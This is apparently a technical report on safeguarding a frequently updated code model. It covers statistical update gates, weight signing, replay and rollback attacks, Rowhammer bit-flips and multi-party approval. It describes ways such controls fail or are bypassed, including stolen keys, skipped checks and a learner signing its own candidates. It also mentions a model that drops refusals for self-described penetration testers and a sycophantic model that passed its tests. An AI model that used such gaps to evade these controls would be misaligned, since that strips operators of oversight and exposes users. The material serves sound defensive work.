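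These failures are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. Most of the classifiers kept the same threshold throughout, and a gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition. In another experiment, on artificial data with Δ = 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe updates and 18.5% of unsafe ones. It also counted as a failure, but Scrivens did not make it stricter over time. More importantly for an update gate, the classifiers used the robot's weights as input, not its behaviour. When Scrivens gave two established safety methods access to the full simulation, they accepted 37 and 78 safe updates and no unsafe ones. CodeBot's gate also runs its candidates, though no test of a language model is as complete as this simulation.

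The proposed verifier works differently. It starts from a version θ₀ that is known to be safe and calculates a distance r within which every other version must be safe too. Let m be the smallest gap between the robot's path and any obstacle, and let L be a limit on how far the path can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The verifier accepts new weights θ only if

|θ − θ₀| < r, where r = m/L.

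The accepted weights form a ball around θ₀. These weights move the path by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. The proof covers only the start and target points that the operator has listed, and it fails if L is too small.

On the robot, the verifier accepted all 500 updates, and none was unsafe. But these updates were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers, and the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million updates of that larger size. The number of accepted updates therefore overstates the verifier's advantage, because many small updates can improve the system less than a few large ones.

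When the system reaches the edge of the ball, an operator can verify the current version in full and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot arm with obstacles, using five random seeds. Four runs had no false acceptances, and the fifth had six in 400 checks. In a representative run, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm improved, leaving almost no room for further updates.

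The verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to the weights. The impossibility result does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe versions, which makes the overlap assumption false there. The theory therefore supports using any gate that can identify a region free of unsafe updates. For CodeBot, the difficulty is defining "unsafe" precisely enough to identify such a region.

Scrivens ran a test on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions sampled from inside the ball met this standard. Perplexity is easy to measure, but low perplexity doesn't show that a model is safe, because a version of CodeBot that had learned to write malware on request could predict ordinary text as well as before. Scrivens also estimated L from sampled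 changes and multiplied the estimate by five, so the result is not a proof even for perplexity.

A larger experiment used a test closer to the ordinary meaning of safety. Scrivens trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps and checked the model with ten adversarial prompts whenever it left the ball. 158 steps stayed inside the ball and were accepted without a check, and the model passed all 42 checks. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 checks failed, and the final model did not count as safe. Scrivens presents the experiment as a test of the mechanism and acknowledges that the ten prompts do not establish safety in production. If L is right, the verifier can extend a test result to nearby weights, but it can't make the test more thorough.

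### Giving each test a share of an error budget

A gate that keeps classifying candidates can still limit its accumulated errors, as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a preprint since revised, show. The operator chooses a total error budget, say 5%, and gives the k-th test a share of it:

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

Here αₖ is the highest permitted chance of accepting the k-th candidate if it is no better than the incumbent. It is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.045% for the tenth and about one in 61 million for the 1,752nd. Because the values of αₖ add up to 5%, the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

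These shares shrink fast enough that Scrivens's impossibility result would apply to a gate that always used the same amount of evidence. Wu and colleagues avoid it by collecting more evidence for later tests. For one simple method, they calculate that about 59,000 questions in the first test and 165,000 in the 1,752nd are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of 2 percentage points. The permitted error is more than a million times smaller by the later test, but the test is less than three times as long. Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of questions.

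Without such a budget, errors can accumulate quickly. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical method. In 76.5% of the runs, a policy that adopted every change that looked better on eight sampled tasks adopted at least one worthless or harmful change within 40 rounds. In another preprint, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds a similar budget into a coding agent. On 52 programming tasks, the full set of added mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These figures don't measure how often the gate let through a bad change.

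This guarantee, like that of Xie's gate, covers only what the operator measures. CodeBot's operator therefore needs a separate test, with its own share of the budget, for each kind of behaviour that must not get worse.

Researchers first studied the problem of accumulated approvals closely in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration had been approving only "locked" algorithms, and in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several such rules to look for "bio-creep", a gradual decline in performance through approvals that each permit a small loss.

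In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. A rule that compared it only with the latest approved version let the share of sick patients it detected fall from 78.8% to 71.5%. A rule that compared it with every approved version, under a limit on total errors, kept the share at 77.8%. In a second simulation, proposals alternately got better and worse. A rule that compared them only with the original version did badly. It approved more than 40 updates and ended at 74.9%, while the rule that compared them with every approved version ended at 79.9%.

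Feng and colleagues limit bad approvals to an average of at most 0.2 in a moving window of 15 rounds. At that rate, CodeBot's gate could make about 23 bad approvals a year. They also considered a window that never ends, but the gate would then keep using up its error allowance without regaining any, and would approve very little. They concluded that an automatic rule can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss of benefit. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years and that the automatic rule approve updates in between.

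Such calculations also assume that conditions stay roughly the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 follow-up, points out that earlier methods control the error rate only when the data distribution stays the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates whose relative merits kept changing, their controlled gate ended with a detection rate of 63%, compared with 77% for a model that never changed. A budget can't protect CodeBot's users if last month's test questions no longer resemble their requests.

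### How a test set wears out

Suppose CodeBot's operator tests every candidate on the same 1,000 questions, and each candidate's true accuracy on such questions is 80%. Luck alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If 1,752 candidates make independent errors, the best score is expected to be about 84%. An operator who promoted that candidate would see an apparent four-point improvement that was due only to luck.

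Feedback makes this worse. *Climbing a shaky ladder*, a 2017 paper on reused tests, explains that when developers use test results to choose their next model, that model depends on the test data, and the usual margins of error no longer apply. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. CodeBot's learner has no access to them, but it starts each round from the version that passed, so every promotion gives it some information about the test.

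Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, addressed this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a team can't learn from small fluctuations. The published score stays close to the true performance of the team's best model, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test examples. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples.

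*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small, and proposes publishing a score computed on a random resample of the data. The 2017 paper adds randomness to the algorithm and reduces the error to about 1/n^0.4, so halving the error takes fewer than six times as many examples.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with rules for the size of a test set. Its basic formula requires about 46,000 labelled examples to measure one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. The table gives the paper's figure for 32 models and the result of the same formula for CodeBot's 1,752 updates.

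| What the developer learns | 32 models | 1,752 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63,000 | 83,000 |
| Pass or fail after every test | 157,000 | 6.1 million |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set after each pass | 63,000 per set | 83,000 per set |

The second row grows so fast because a developer who sees H results could have seen any of 2ᴴ sequences of passes and failures, and might have built a different model after each, so the test has to be reliable for all of those models. In the third row, the first pass retires the test set, so the developer can only have seen failures on the current one. That leaves only H possible histories, and the requirement is no larger than for a developer who learns nothing.

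The third rule suits an update gate well, because an operator can hide the details of a failure from the learner but not a promotion, since the learner trains on the promoted version. The more often candidates pass, the more new examples the rule requires. If half of CodeBot's candidates passed, the operator would need a new set of 83,000 examples about every ten hours. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000–60,000 examples in a day at two seconds each, but judging whether a piece of code is secure takes much longer than two seconds.

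Comparing a new model with the old one takes fewer labels when the two closely resemble each other. If both give the same answer, the example can't change which is more accurate, so nobody needs to label it. When at most 10% of predictions differ, a single comparison needs about 2,200 labels. This method works for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, but two versions of CodeBot will often write different code for the same request even when both are right.

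More recent methods use the existing evidence more efficiently. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, from 2022, tests successive updates on one data set and transfers the error allowance of each successful test to later ones. In Wu and colleagues' method, an operator can draw new random samples from a fixed pool of questions after each candidate is final. The guarantee covers performance on that pool alone, so a candidate that fits the pool's peculiarities could pass without violating the guarantee.

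### Fewer updates and faster rollback

An operator can also reduce the number of decisions. Combining a month of five-hourly updates into one candidate cuts the gate's decisions from 1,752 a year to 12, but slows learning. The yearly risk falls to 1.2% only if the monthly candidate is no more likely to be harmful than a five-hourly one, which is doubtful because it combines 146 updates. If each update has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, about 95% of monthly candidates will contain at least one harmful update. A gate that still missed 5% of harmful candidates would accept at least one in about 44% of years, and it would reject roughly nine candidates in ten.

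Larger updates can still be safer, because the operator has a month to test each one and the faults may be easier to see. This benefit comes from better tests, not just from making fewer decisions. An operator could get part of it by sending small updates through the ordinary gate and running a full evaluation every few weeks, much as Feng and colleagues proposed for medical software.

Stricter thresholds reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections unless the operator also lengthens the test. Fresh questions prevent the rise in the gate's error rate that comes from reusing old ones. Neither measure helps with a fault that no question covers, such as sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests did not cover.

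Rollback limits how long the damage lasts. With 1.75 false acceptances a year, CodeBot's users would spend fewer than two days a year with a harmful version if the operator noticed and reversed each one within a day. If that took a month, they would spend more than seven weeks. The conditions in Scrivens's theory don't distinguish between these outcomes, because they include the number of unsafe acceptances but not how long each one lasts or how much harm it does.

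Fast updating makes rollback harder because the learner trains the next candidate from the harmful version. After a day, four or five newer versions may have inherited the fault, and the operator has to discard them too. Wu and colleagues note that restoring a checkpoint doesn't recover used resources or missed opportunities. If faults are brief and minor, an operator may reasonably tolerate a few false acceptances a year and rely on rollback. If one bad version could help an attacker do irreversible damage, the operator has to stop it before release.

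## Signed weight versions

An update gate can stop a harmful candidate only if the weights that enter service are the ones it tested. After testing, the files sit in storage and travel over a network, where a disk error, an engineer's script or an intruder could change them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an insider case at ByteDance, in which an intern sabotaged the company's internal models. If the approved version is signed, every serving machine can check that it has the right weights before loading them.

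### Hashes, manifests, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of a 100-gigabyte file gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, because there are far more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Comparing two files' hashes is therefore a reliable way to check whether the files are identical.

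A checkpoint usually consists of several files: the weights, often split into parts, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends listing all the files with their hashes in a manifest and signing the whole list once, instead of signing each file separately. If CodeBot's operator signed the files separately, a server could combine today's weights with last month's tokenizer, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested the combination. Other documents can identify the entire checkpoint by its root hash, a further hash computed from the list.

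The signer computes a digital signature from the manifest using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that manifest, but cannot produce a valid signature for a different one.

A transparency log is a record of signatures that accepts new entries but lets nobody change or delete old ones. It supplies a proof of inclusion, a short piece of data showing that a signature is in the log, and a server can refuse any signature that lacks one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a rogue employee therefore cannot release a model in the company's name without leaving an entry that the company can find.

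The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing format, OMS, combines these parts. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its software library in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format two months later. The signature is in a separate file, so signing leaves the model's files unchanged and works for any type of model. A signer can use a company's existing certificates, a plain key pair, or Sigstore, a service that issues certificates valid just long enough to sign one model.

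NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the format.

### One checkpoint from signing to refusal

Suppose a CodeBot candidate, checkpoint G, consists of four files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer.

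1. The gate saves G, computes the six hashes and writes the manifest.
2. After the tests and approvals, it confirms that the hashes are still the same, signs the manifest and enters the signature in the log.
3. It adds the six files and the signature file to the approved store.
4. A serving machine copies everything from the store. It checks the signature with a public key that the operator installed earlier, and checks that the operator's policy allows this signer to release CodeBot.
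5. The machine computes the six hashes from its own copies and compares them with the manifest.
6. If all six match, it loads the weights.

Suppose a disk error flips one bit in the third file of weights, so one of the six hashes no longer matches. CoSAI's rule requires every component to match, so the machine refuses the whole checkpoint and the incumbent stays in service. The mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or an attack, or how much of the file has changed. The machine should also refuse files that the manifest doesn't list, because a program that checks only the listed files would miss them.

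The signature check has to come before the machine opens the files, because some formats for saving models can contain code that runs on loading. Google warns that attackers can exploit this. An operator can also ban such formats, and CoSAI gives a ban on one of them, pickle, as an example of a sensible policy.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature can't be used to detect a change made between training and publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between. For the same reason, CodeBot's gate computes the hashes before the tests and checks them again afterwards.

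To check a model's signature, a user following NVIDIA's instructions downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command. But the certificate comes from the catalogue's own web address, so an intruder who controlled that address could replace all three files and the check would still succeed. CodeBot's serving machines avoid this risk because they already have the public key.

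### How long signing and checking take

Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign or check a model, because the machine must read every byte of the model, while the signature covers only the short manifest. Sigstore reports 2.1 seconds to sign the 14-gigabyte model Falcon-7B and 1.8 seconds to check it. Checking at that speed means reading almost 8 gigabytes a second, which requires many processors working at once. Sigstore's notes on an early benchmark describe a single run on a machine with 48 virtual processors that hashed one-gigabyte pieces in parallel.

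The preprint *Modelstamp* (2026) measured a much slower check, at 3.3 seconds for a file of about one gigabyte, and warns that its speed may not apply to other equipment. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a 131-gigabyte version of the language model Llama 3.1. Checking it would take about 17 seconds at Sigstore's rate and nearly seven minutes at *Modelstamp*'s. Even seven minutes is little more than 2% of Cursor's five-hour cycle. The delay matters more when an operator needs extra machines during a surge in traffic, and it could tempt engineers to skip the check.

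Gan and Ghodsi reduce the delay by hashing the weights on the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Their fastest design was usually 11 to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, which took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights. But the ordinary processor hashed the model sequentially. At four bytes per weight, 26 seconds is a quarter of a gigabyte a second, about a thirtieth of Sigstore's rate, so parallel hashing on ordinary processors could remove much of the GPU's advantage.

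Figures for still larger models are mostly estimates. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, an Intel Labs preprint, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that an ordinary check of a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes. They also estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each takes 50–100 hours, or only 36–72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

Hashing a model as a Merkle tree can save time when an update changes only part of it. The machine hashes small blocks of data separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. A 100-gigabyte model in blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 12 million blocks. If one block changes, the machine has to recompute only that block's hash and the 24 hashes above it. Ordinary training changes nearly all the weights, so the saving is small unless the update is an adapter. A serving machine that has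 already checked and loaded the base model then needs to hash only the adapter. The manifest should still list both, because an adapter tested with one base model may behave differently with another.

### Four properties and the signed test record

Before serving a checkpoint, an operator needs to establish four properties.

| Property | What establishes it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
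| The weights are unaltered | Matching hashes in a signed manifest | A changed file enters service |
| They come from the stated signer | A valid signature from a trusted key | An intruder supplies other weights with their own manifest |
| They are the current version | A signed version number and expiry date | An old version returns to service |
| They passed the tests | A signed test record with the same root hash | An untested candidate enters service |

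A signature alone shows only that the weights are unaltered and were signed by someone with the signer's key. The check uses the manifest, the signature and the public key. None of these changes when the operator releases a newer version, so the older version still passes. They also contain no test results. If the learner had a signing key, it could sign every candidate straight after training, and all the signatures would be valid. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

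To establish that the weights passed, the gate has to sign a statement about the tests. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, claims about how somebody made it, and claims about its properties, such as a score on a benchmark. CodeBot's gate could make a property claim in a test record containing G's root hash, the hash of the test suite, the scores of G, the incumbent and the anchor, the permitted losses, the date and the verdict. It would sign the record with a key that the learner cannot use. A serving machine that computes the root hash r from its own files would then require

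root hash in the manifest = r,
root hash in the test record = r,
verdict = pass,

and valid signatures on both documents.

The shared hash prevents anyone from attaching G's good results to a different checkpoint. It also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer quantizing G after the tests. The new files have a different hash and no test record, so the serving machines reject them until the gate has tested the quantized version.

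The record proves only that someone with the gate's key claimed the weights passed. The tests may have been poor, or the gate may never have run them. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, but this doesn't protect them from the first false claim. An auditor can check the claim by rerunning the tests on the stored checkpoint, since the hash guarantees that its weights are the ones named in the record.

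When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS in June 2025, its field for extra information was not yet supported, and Google described signed evaluation results as future work. An operator who adopted the format then had to keep a separate record of tests. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity on the way to signed evaluation results. A company first signs its models, then links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, and finally adds structured claims that software can compare with a policy.

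The links are particularly useful after a false acceptance. When a learner trains every candidate from the incumbent, several successors may inherit a harmful version's fault before anyone notices. If each record names the version that training started from, the operator can list all the descendants and withdraw them.

### Replayed versions and withheld updates

Suppose checkpoint F, G's predecessor, stops refusing requests whenever a user claims to be a penetration tester, and G fixes this. An attacker who has no keys but controls the connection between the approved store and the serving machines can send F again, with its original signature and test record. Every hash matches, both signatures are valid, and F did pass its tests. This is called a replay or rollback attack. The attacker could also withhold G and keep sending last week's documents, so that the machines cannot detect that an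 update exists.

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates from 2009, addresses both attacks. It makes no assumptions about what the files contain, so an operator can use it for weights. It relies on signed lists that describe the files. Each list has a version number and an expiry date, and separate roles sign different lists.

| Role | What it signs | Recommended place for the key |
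|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use and how many must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online, for frequent automatic signing |

A serving machine starts with a root list the operator installed, then looks for a newer one. It next fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the weights, in that order. For each list, it verifies the signatures and checks that the version number isn't lower than the last one it accepted and that the list hadn't expired when the update began. If any check fails, it abandons the update and reports the reason.

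If an attacker replays an old targets list, the machines reject it because its version number is too low. If the attacker withholds updates instead, the machines detect a problem when their latest timestamp expires. If each timestamp is valid for a day, the attacker can hide version G for at most a day before this happens. A shorter validity period reveals the attack sooner, but a brief fault in the signing process will then look like an attack.

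The Update Framework lets the operator decide how to respond to an expired timestamp. If CodeBot's machines stopped answering whenever a timestamp expired, an attacker could shut down the service by blocking new timestamps. It is usually better to keep the loaded version in service, refuse to load anything else and raise an alarm. Stopping the service makes sense only if the missing update might fix a fault too dangerous to tolerate.

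Separating signing roles limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay online. A thief could use it to hide new releases until another list expired, but not to approve new weights. A role can also require a threshold of signatures from different keys, such as two of three, so that stealing one is not enough. Who should hold those keys depends on who should approve updates.

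These defences are weaker on new machines. The rule about version numbers requires a record of the last number a machine accepted, which a machine that has just joined the service doesn't have. It relies on expiry dates alone unless the operator includes recent lists in its initial software.

Some engineers doubt that frequent re-signing is worth the trouble. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it by far the most controversial part of the framework and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. An operator that owns its store, network and servers may face few attackers who can replay an old version. But the same check also catches the operator's own mistakes, such as a server that an engineer has restored from an old backup.

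The rule protects only machines that apply it correctly. Cybersecurity Help describes a flaw in the Go-language version of The Update Framework. The program did not properly check for old lists from any role except root, so an attacker could force it to install outdated software.

Frequent updates are also hard to sign under the specification, which forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. An operator who releases a version every five hours would have to fetch offline keys 1,752 times a year or break that rule.

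### Releasing old weights under a new number

Refusing old versions seems to rule out an authorised rollback. Suppose users discover that G, the current version, writes insecure code, and the operator wants to return to F, which has a less serious fault. The serving machines are configured to reject anything older than G's list.

Because version numbers belong to the targets lists rather than the weights, the operator can sign a new list with a higher number that names F again.

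| Targets list | Checkpoint it names | Serving machines' response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | F | Accept |
| 8 | G | Accept, because 8 is higher than 7 |
| 9 | F | Accept, because 9 is higher than 8 |
| 7, replayed | F | Refuse |
| 8, replayed | G | Refuse |

List 7 and list 9 name the same weights, but the machines accept only list 9, which shows that the operator wants F in service now. The new number also stops an attacker from bringing G back by replaying list 8. If the operator had instead lowered the minimum number to allow list 7 again, the machines would accept list 8 as well.

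F's files stay the same, so their hashes, manifest and test record remain valid. The version number should appear only in the list, because if it were in the manifest, changing it would change the root hash and F's test record would no longer match.

However, if the operator also gives test records an expiry date, an urgent rollback will fail once the previous approved version's record has expired. The gate can prevent this by retesting that version whenever it retests the incumbent.

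The rollback also needs signatures, possibly in the middle of the night. The key holders could prepare by signing list 9 along with list 8 and keeping list 9 unpublished. A serving machine accepts a targets list only if the current snapshot includes its number, so a leaked copy of list 9 would have no effect by itself. If the rollback isn't needed, the next ordinary release can use number 10. A canary's automatic rollback needs no new list because the incumbent is still approved and in service.

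An attacker with stolen snapshot and timestamp keys could publish lists with enormous version numbers, and the machines would then reject every later genuine list as old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root role replaces the stolen keys, and each machine then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot, along with their version numbers.

### Stolen keys, harmful models and skipped checks

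All these checks rely on keys, and anyone who steals enough of them can release any weights as an official version. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds incident, in which customers received malicious software that carried valid signatures. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no permanent key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the account or training job that requests certificates can still sign.

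The transparency log helps the operator discover such misuse afterwards. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to watch the log for their own identity. If CodeBot's operator checks it hourly, a false release could be in service for nearly an hour before anyone notices. The theft of enough root keys to meet the threshold is far worse. In that case, The Update Framework advises assuming that the attackers have installed malware on the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

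A harmful model can also have a valid signature. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed the company's tests, so a signed test record would have shown a pass. Google limits its guarantee to cases where the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If someone has poisoned the training data, the signature shows only that the resulting weights reached the server unchanged. The signature also does not cover the serving software, and the faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025 occurred with unaltered weights.

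A signature protects nobody if the serving program doesn't check it. Unverified weights can bypass the gate if an emergency option starts a server without the check, or if a second loading program never had one. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature every time a model is used. As in Schröder's gate, the operator can also have each machine report the hash of what it loads, and investigate any machine that reports an unexpected hash or none.

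A program that checks the weights can still load the wrong ones if it hashes a file and then reads the file again to load it, because someone could change the file in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A loader can close it by hashing the bytes it has already read into memory and using those same bytes. Gan and Ghodsi's method hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, which also covers changes made while the weights move from storage.

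A signature check is reliable only if the machine running it is secure, since an intruder who controls the machine could report success whatever the result. Spoczynski and Melara propose having the hardware certify that the check ran unmodified. This part of their design depends on a future Intel technology for connecting GPUs securely.

### Changes in memory after loading

Signed weights can still change while they are in use. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. The attack used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets activity in one part of memory change bits stored in another. The checkpoint on disk stays intact, so its hash and signature remain valid.

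Lin and colleagues changed one bit of one weight in each of five older image-recognition models, and the models' accuracy fell from 57–80% to about 0.1% or less. The weights were 16-bit numbers, in which some bits set the number's scale. Changing the most significant of these from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The effect depended on the bit's location. Two of the four bit changes they tried caused this collapse, while the other two lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

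The attack requires unusual conditions, since the attacker's program has to share the GPU with the victim's and the memory's error correction has to be off. Lin and colleagues found no changed bits on the two other GPUs they tested, a data-centre A100 and a laptop RTX 3080. They did not test language models. A collapse as complete as the one they caused would show up immediately in CodeBot's error rates, but a subtle change in its refusals might not.

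Turning on error correction, which repairs single changed bits, stops the demonstrated attack. On the A6000, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up 6.5% of the memory. Newer data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have error correction built into their memory, although several changed bits close together could still defeat it. An operator can also avoid sharing GPUs with strangers.

Hashing the weights again while they are in GPU memory would catch changes that error correction misses. Spoczynski and Melara's design includes a monitor that checks repeatedly, every 30 seconds in their example. Such a monitor cannot prevent a change, and users could receive answers from the altered weights until the next check. When it finds a mismatch, the operator can take that machine out of service and reload the signed version.

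## Approval by more than one party

If one engineer at CodeBot's operator holds the key that signs releases, that engineer can put any file into service, and so can anyone who steals the key or talks the engineer into using it. A quorum removes this weakness by requiring at least m of n named approvers to agree separately to each release.

### Choosing m and n

A quorum of m out of n approvers tolerates up to m − 1 dishonest approvers and n − m absent ones. Two out of three tolerates one of each, and three out of five tolerates two of each. Two out of two is stricter than two out of three, but releases stop whenever either person is away.

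Suppose each approver independently misses 5% of harmful candidates. If two approvers must both agree, 0.25% of harmful candidates get through. If any two of three are enough and all three vote, about 0.7% get through, because any of three pairs can wrongly approve one. But if each approver is reachable 90% of the time, a two-out-of-two quorum is available only 81% of the time, compared with 97% for two out of three. The operator can recover some of the lost strictness by letting any objection stop the count until the approvers have settled it in writing. Without that rule, an engineer refused by one approver can ask the other two.

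Several common arrangements resemble a quorum but give less protection. One is code review, in which a second engineer reads a change to a program before it takes effect. CodeBot's weights change every five hours because each update uses different data, but its training program may stay the same for months, so code review leaves most weight updates unexamined.

Two people who share one credential do not form a quorum. If both know the password to a release account, each can act alone, and nobody can tell from the log which of them did. An automated check counts as a second party only if someone other than the approver controls it. The check may catch many faults, but if the approver can edit the tests or lower a threshold, one person still controls the release. For the same reason, whoever trained the candidate should not count towards the quorum, a rule known as separation of duty.

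### What each approver signs

Each approver should sign a specific statement, because an approval that amounts to "looks good" gives an investigator nothing to check later. Suppose the learner has trained checkpoint H from the incumbent G, and H's files have the root hash r.

| Approver | Statement | What the approver examines |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The learner trained the files with hash r from G, using only the listed records | Sources, filters and a sample of the records |
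| Tests | The gate ran the listed tests on the files with hash r, and they met every limit | Scores, raw answers, and any repeated or excluded runs |
| Release | The files with hash r may replace G | The other two statements, the hash and the version kept for rollback |

The hash ties the approvals to H's files, as it does in a signed test record. Approvals should also expire, since an approval from March is poor evidence for a release in June.

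Dividing the work in this way conflicts with a plain two-out-of-three count, under which H could enter service without anyone having looked at the data. The operator can instead require one signature per role and name a deputy for each. There are then six possible approvers, but three signatures are enough only if they cover all three roles.

A machine has to enforce the rule. One option is to have each approver sign with a key on a separate device. The serving machines then count the valid signatures, or check a single threshold signature that key holders can produce only if enough of them take part. The other option is an access system, where approvers log in and approve the release, and the system permits it once enough have done so. An access system is easier to run, but its administrator may be able to add a fake approver or change the required number from two to one. Keys have a similar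 weakness, because someone who can edit the list of trusted keys may be able to add a fake one. Any change to the approvers, the required number or the software that counts approvals therefore needs the same quorum as a release.

A gate can require several approvers to release an update but let any one of them stop it. Someone who steals one approver's key can then delay updates but not install harmful weights.

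### What Anthropic and RAND recommend

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) calls "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI and compares it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. The company wanted it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production systems. Employees would instead ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic said that it was putting such controls in place, that even young companies without large resources could do the same, and that governments could require AI suppliers to have them.

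The colleague approves access for a particular person, reason and period, but does not approve a particular checkpoint. During an approved hour, an engineer with write access could replace the tested file with another. An update gate therefore also needs approval tied to the checkpoint's hash.

The research organisation RAND (2024) gave more detailed advice, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts. It describes five security levels for model weights and includes multiparty authorization at level 3, which should withstand criminal groups and disgruntled employees. At this level, at least two people must approve each update to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement by forcing a change through, opening the files directly instead of using the standard tools, or exploiting a known flaw.

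The rule for copying is stricter. Each time someone wants to make full copies of the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, several people, including a key executive, must approve it and fix the number of copies in advance. No more than 20 people should be able to make such copies. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but differed on the details of level 3, so these numbers are only a starting point for an operator.

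Anthropic described its own version of multi-party approval in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. According to its report, an employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. For repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, the company also requires signed code changes, extra review of some changes, and designated teams that own the critical parts. It listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" in these controls among its remaining tasks.

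In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again said that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Both documents exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the protections address. The company defines these as insiders who have permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These insiders matter most for an update gate, because an employee who can never reach such a system probably can't release a candidate.

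### Theft and unauthorised change

RAND's report focuses on theft and copying of weights, not on their integrity (protection against unauthorised change). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* likewise presents two-party authorization as a control against theft. Rules against theft don't automatically cover sabotage, because a saboteur needs to write to the weights rather than read and remove them.

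Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights but give no protection against sabotage. Anthropic has begun to use such limits. RAND suggests that a researcher might be allowed to copy one gigabyte a month from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years, or about eight if a tenth of it were enough to be useful. A saboteur, by contrast, sends data inwards and may need to change only the few bytes that name the version in service.

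Some of the methods carry over. RAND recommends keeping a read-only, hashed copy of all security software and frequently comparing it with the software in use. It notes that operators can extend this method to protect integrity more broadly. Two-party approval also works for either purpose if it covers writing as well as reading.

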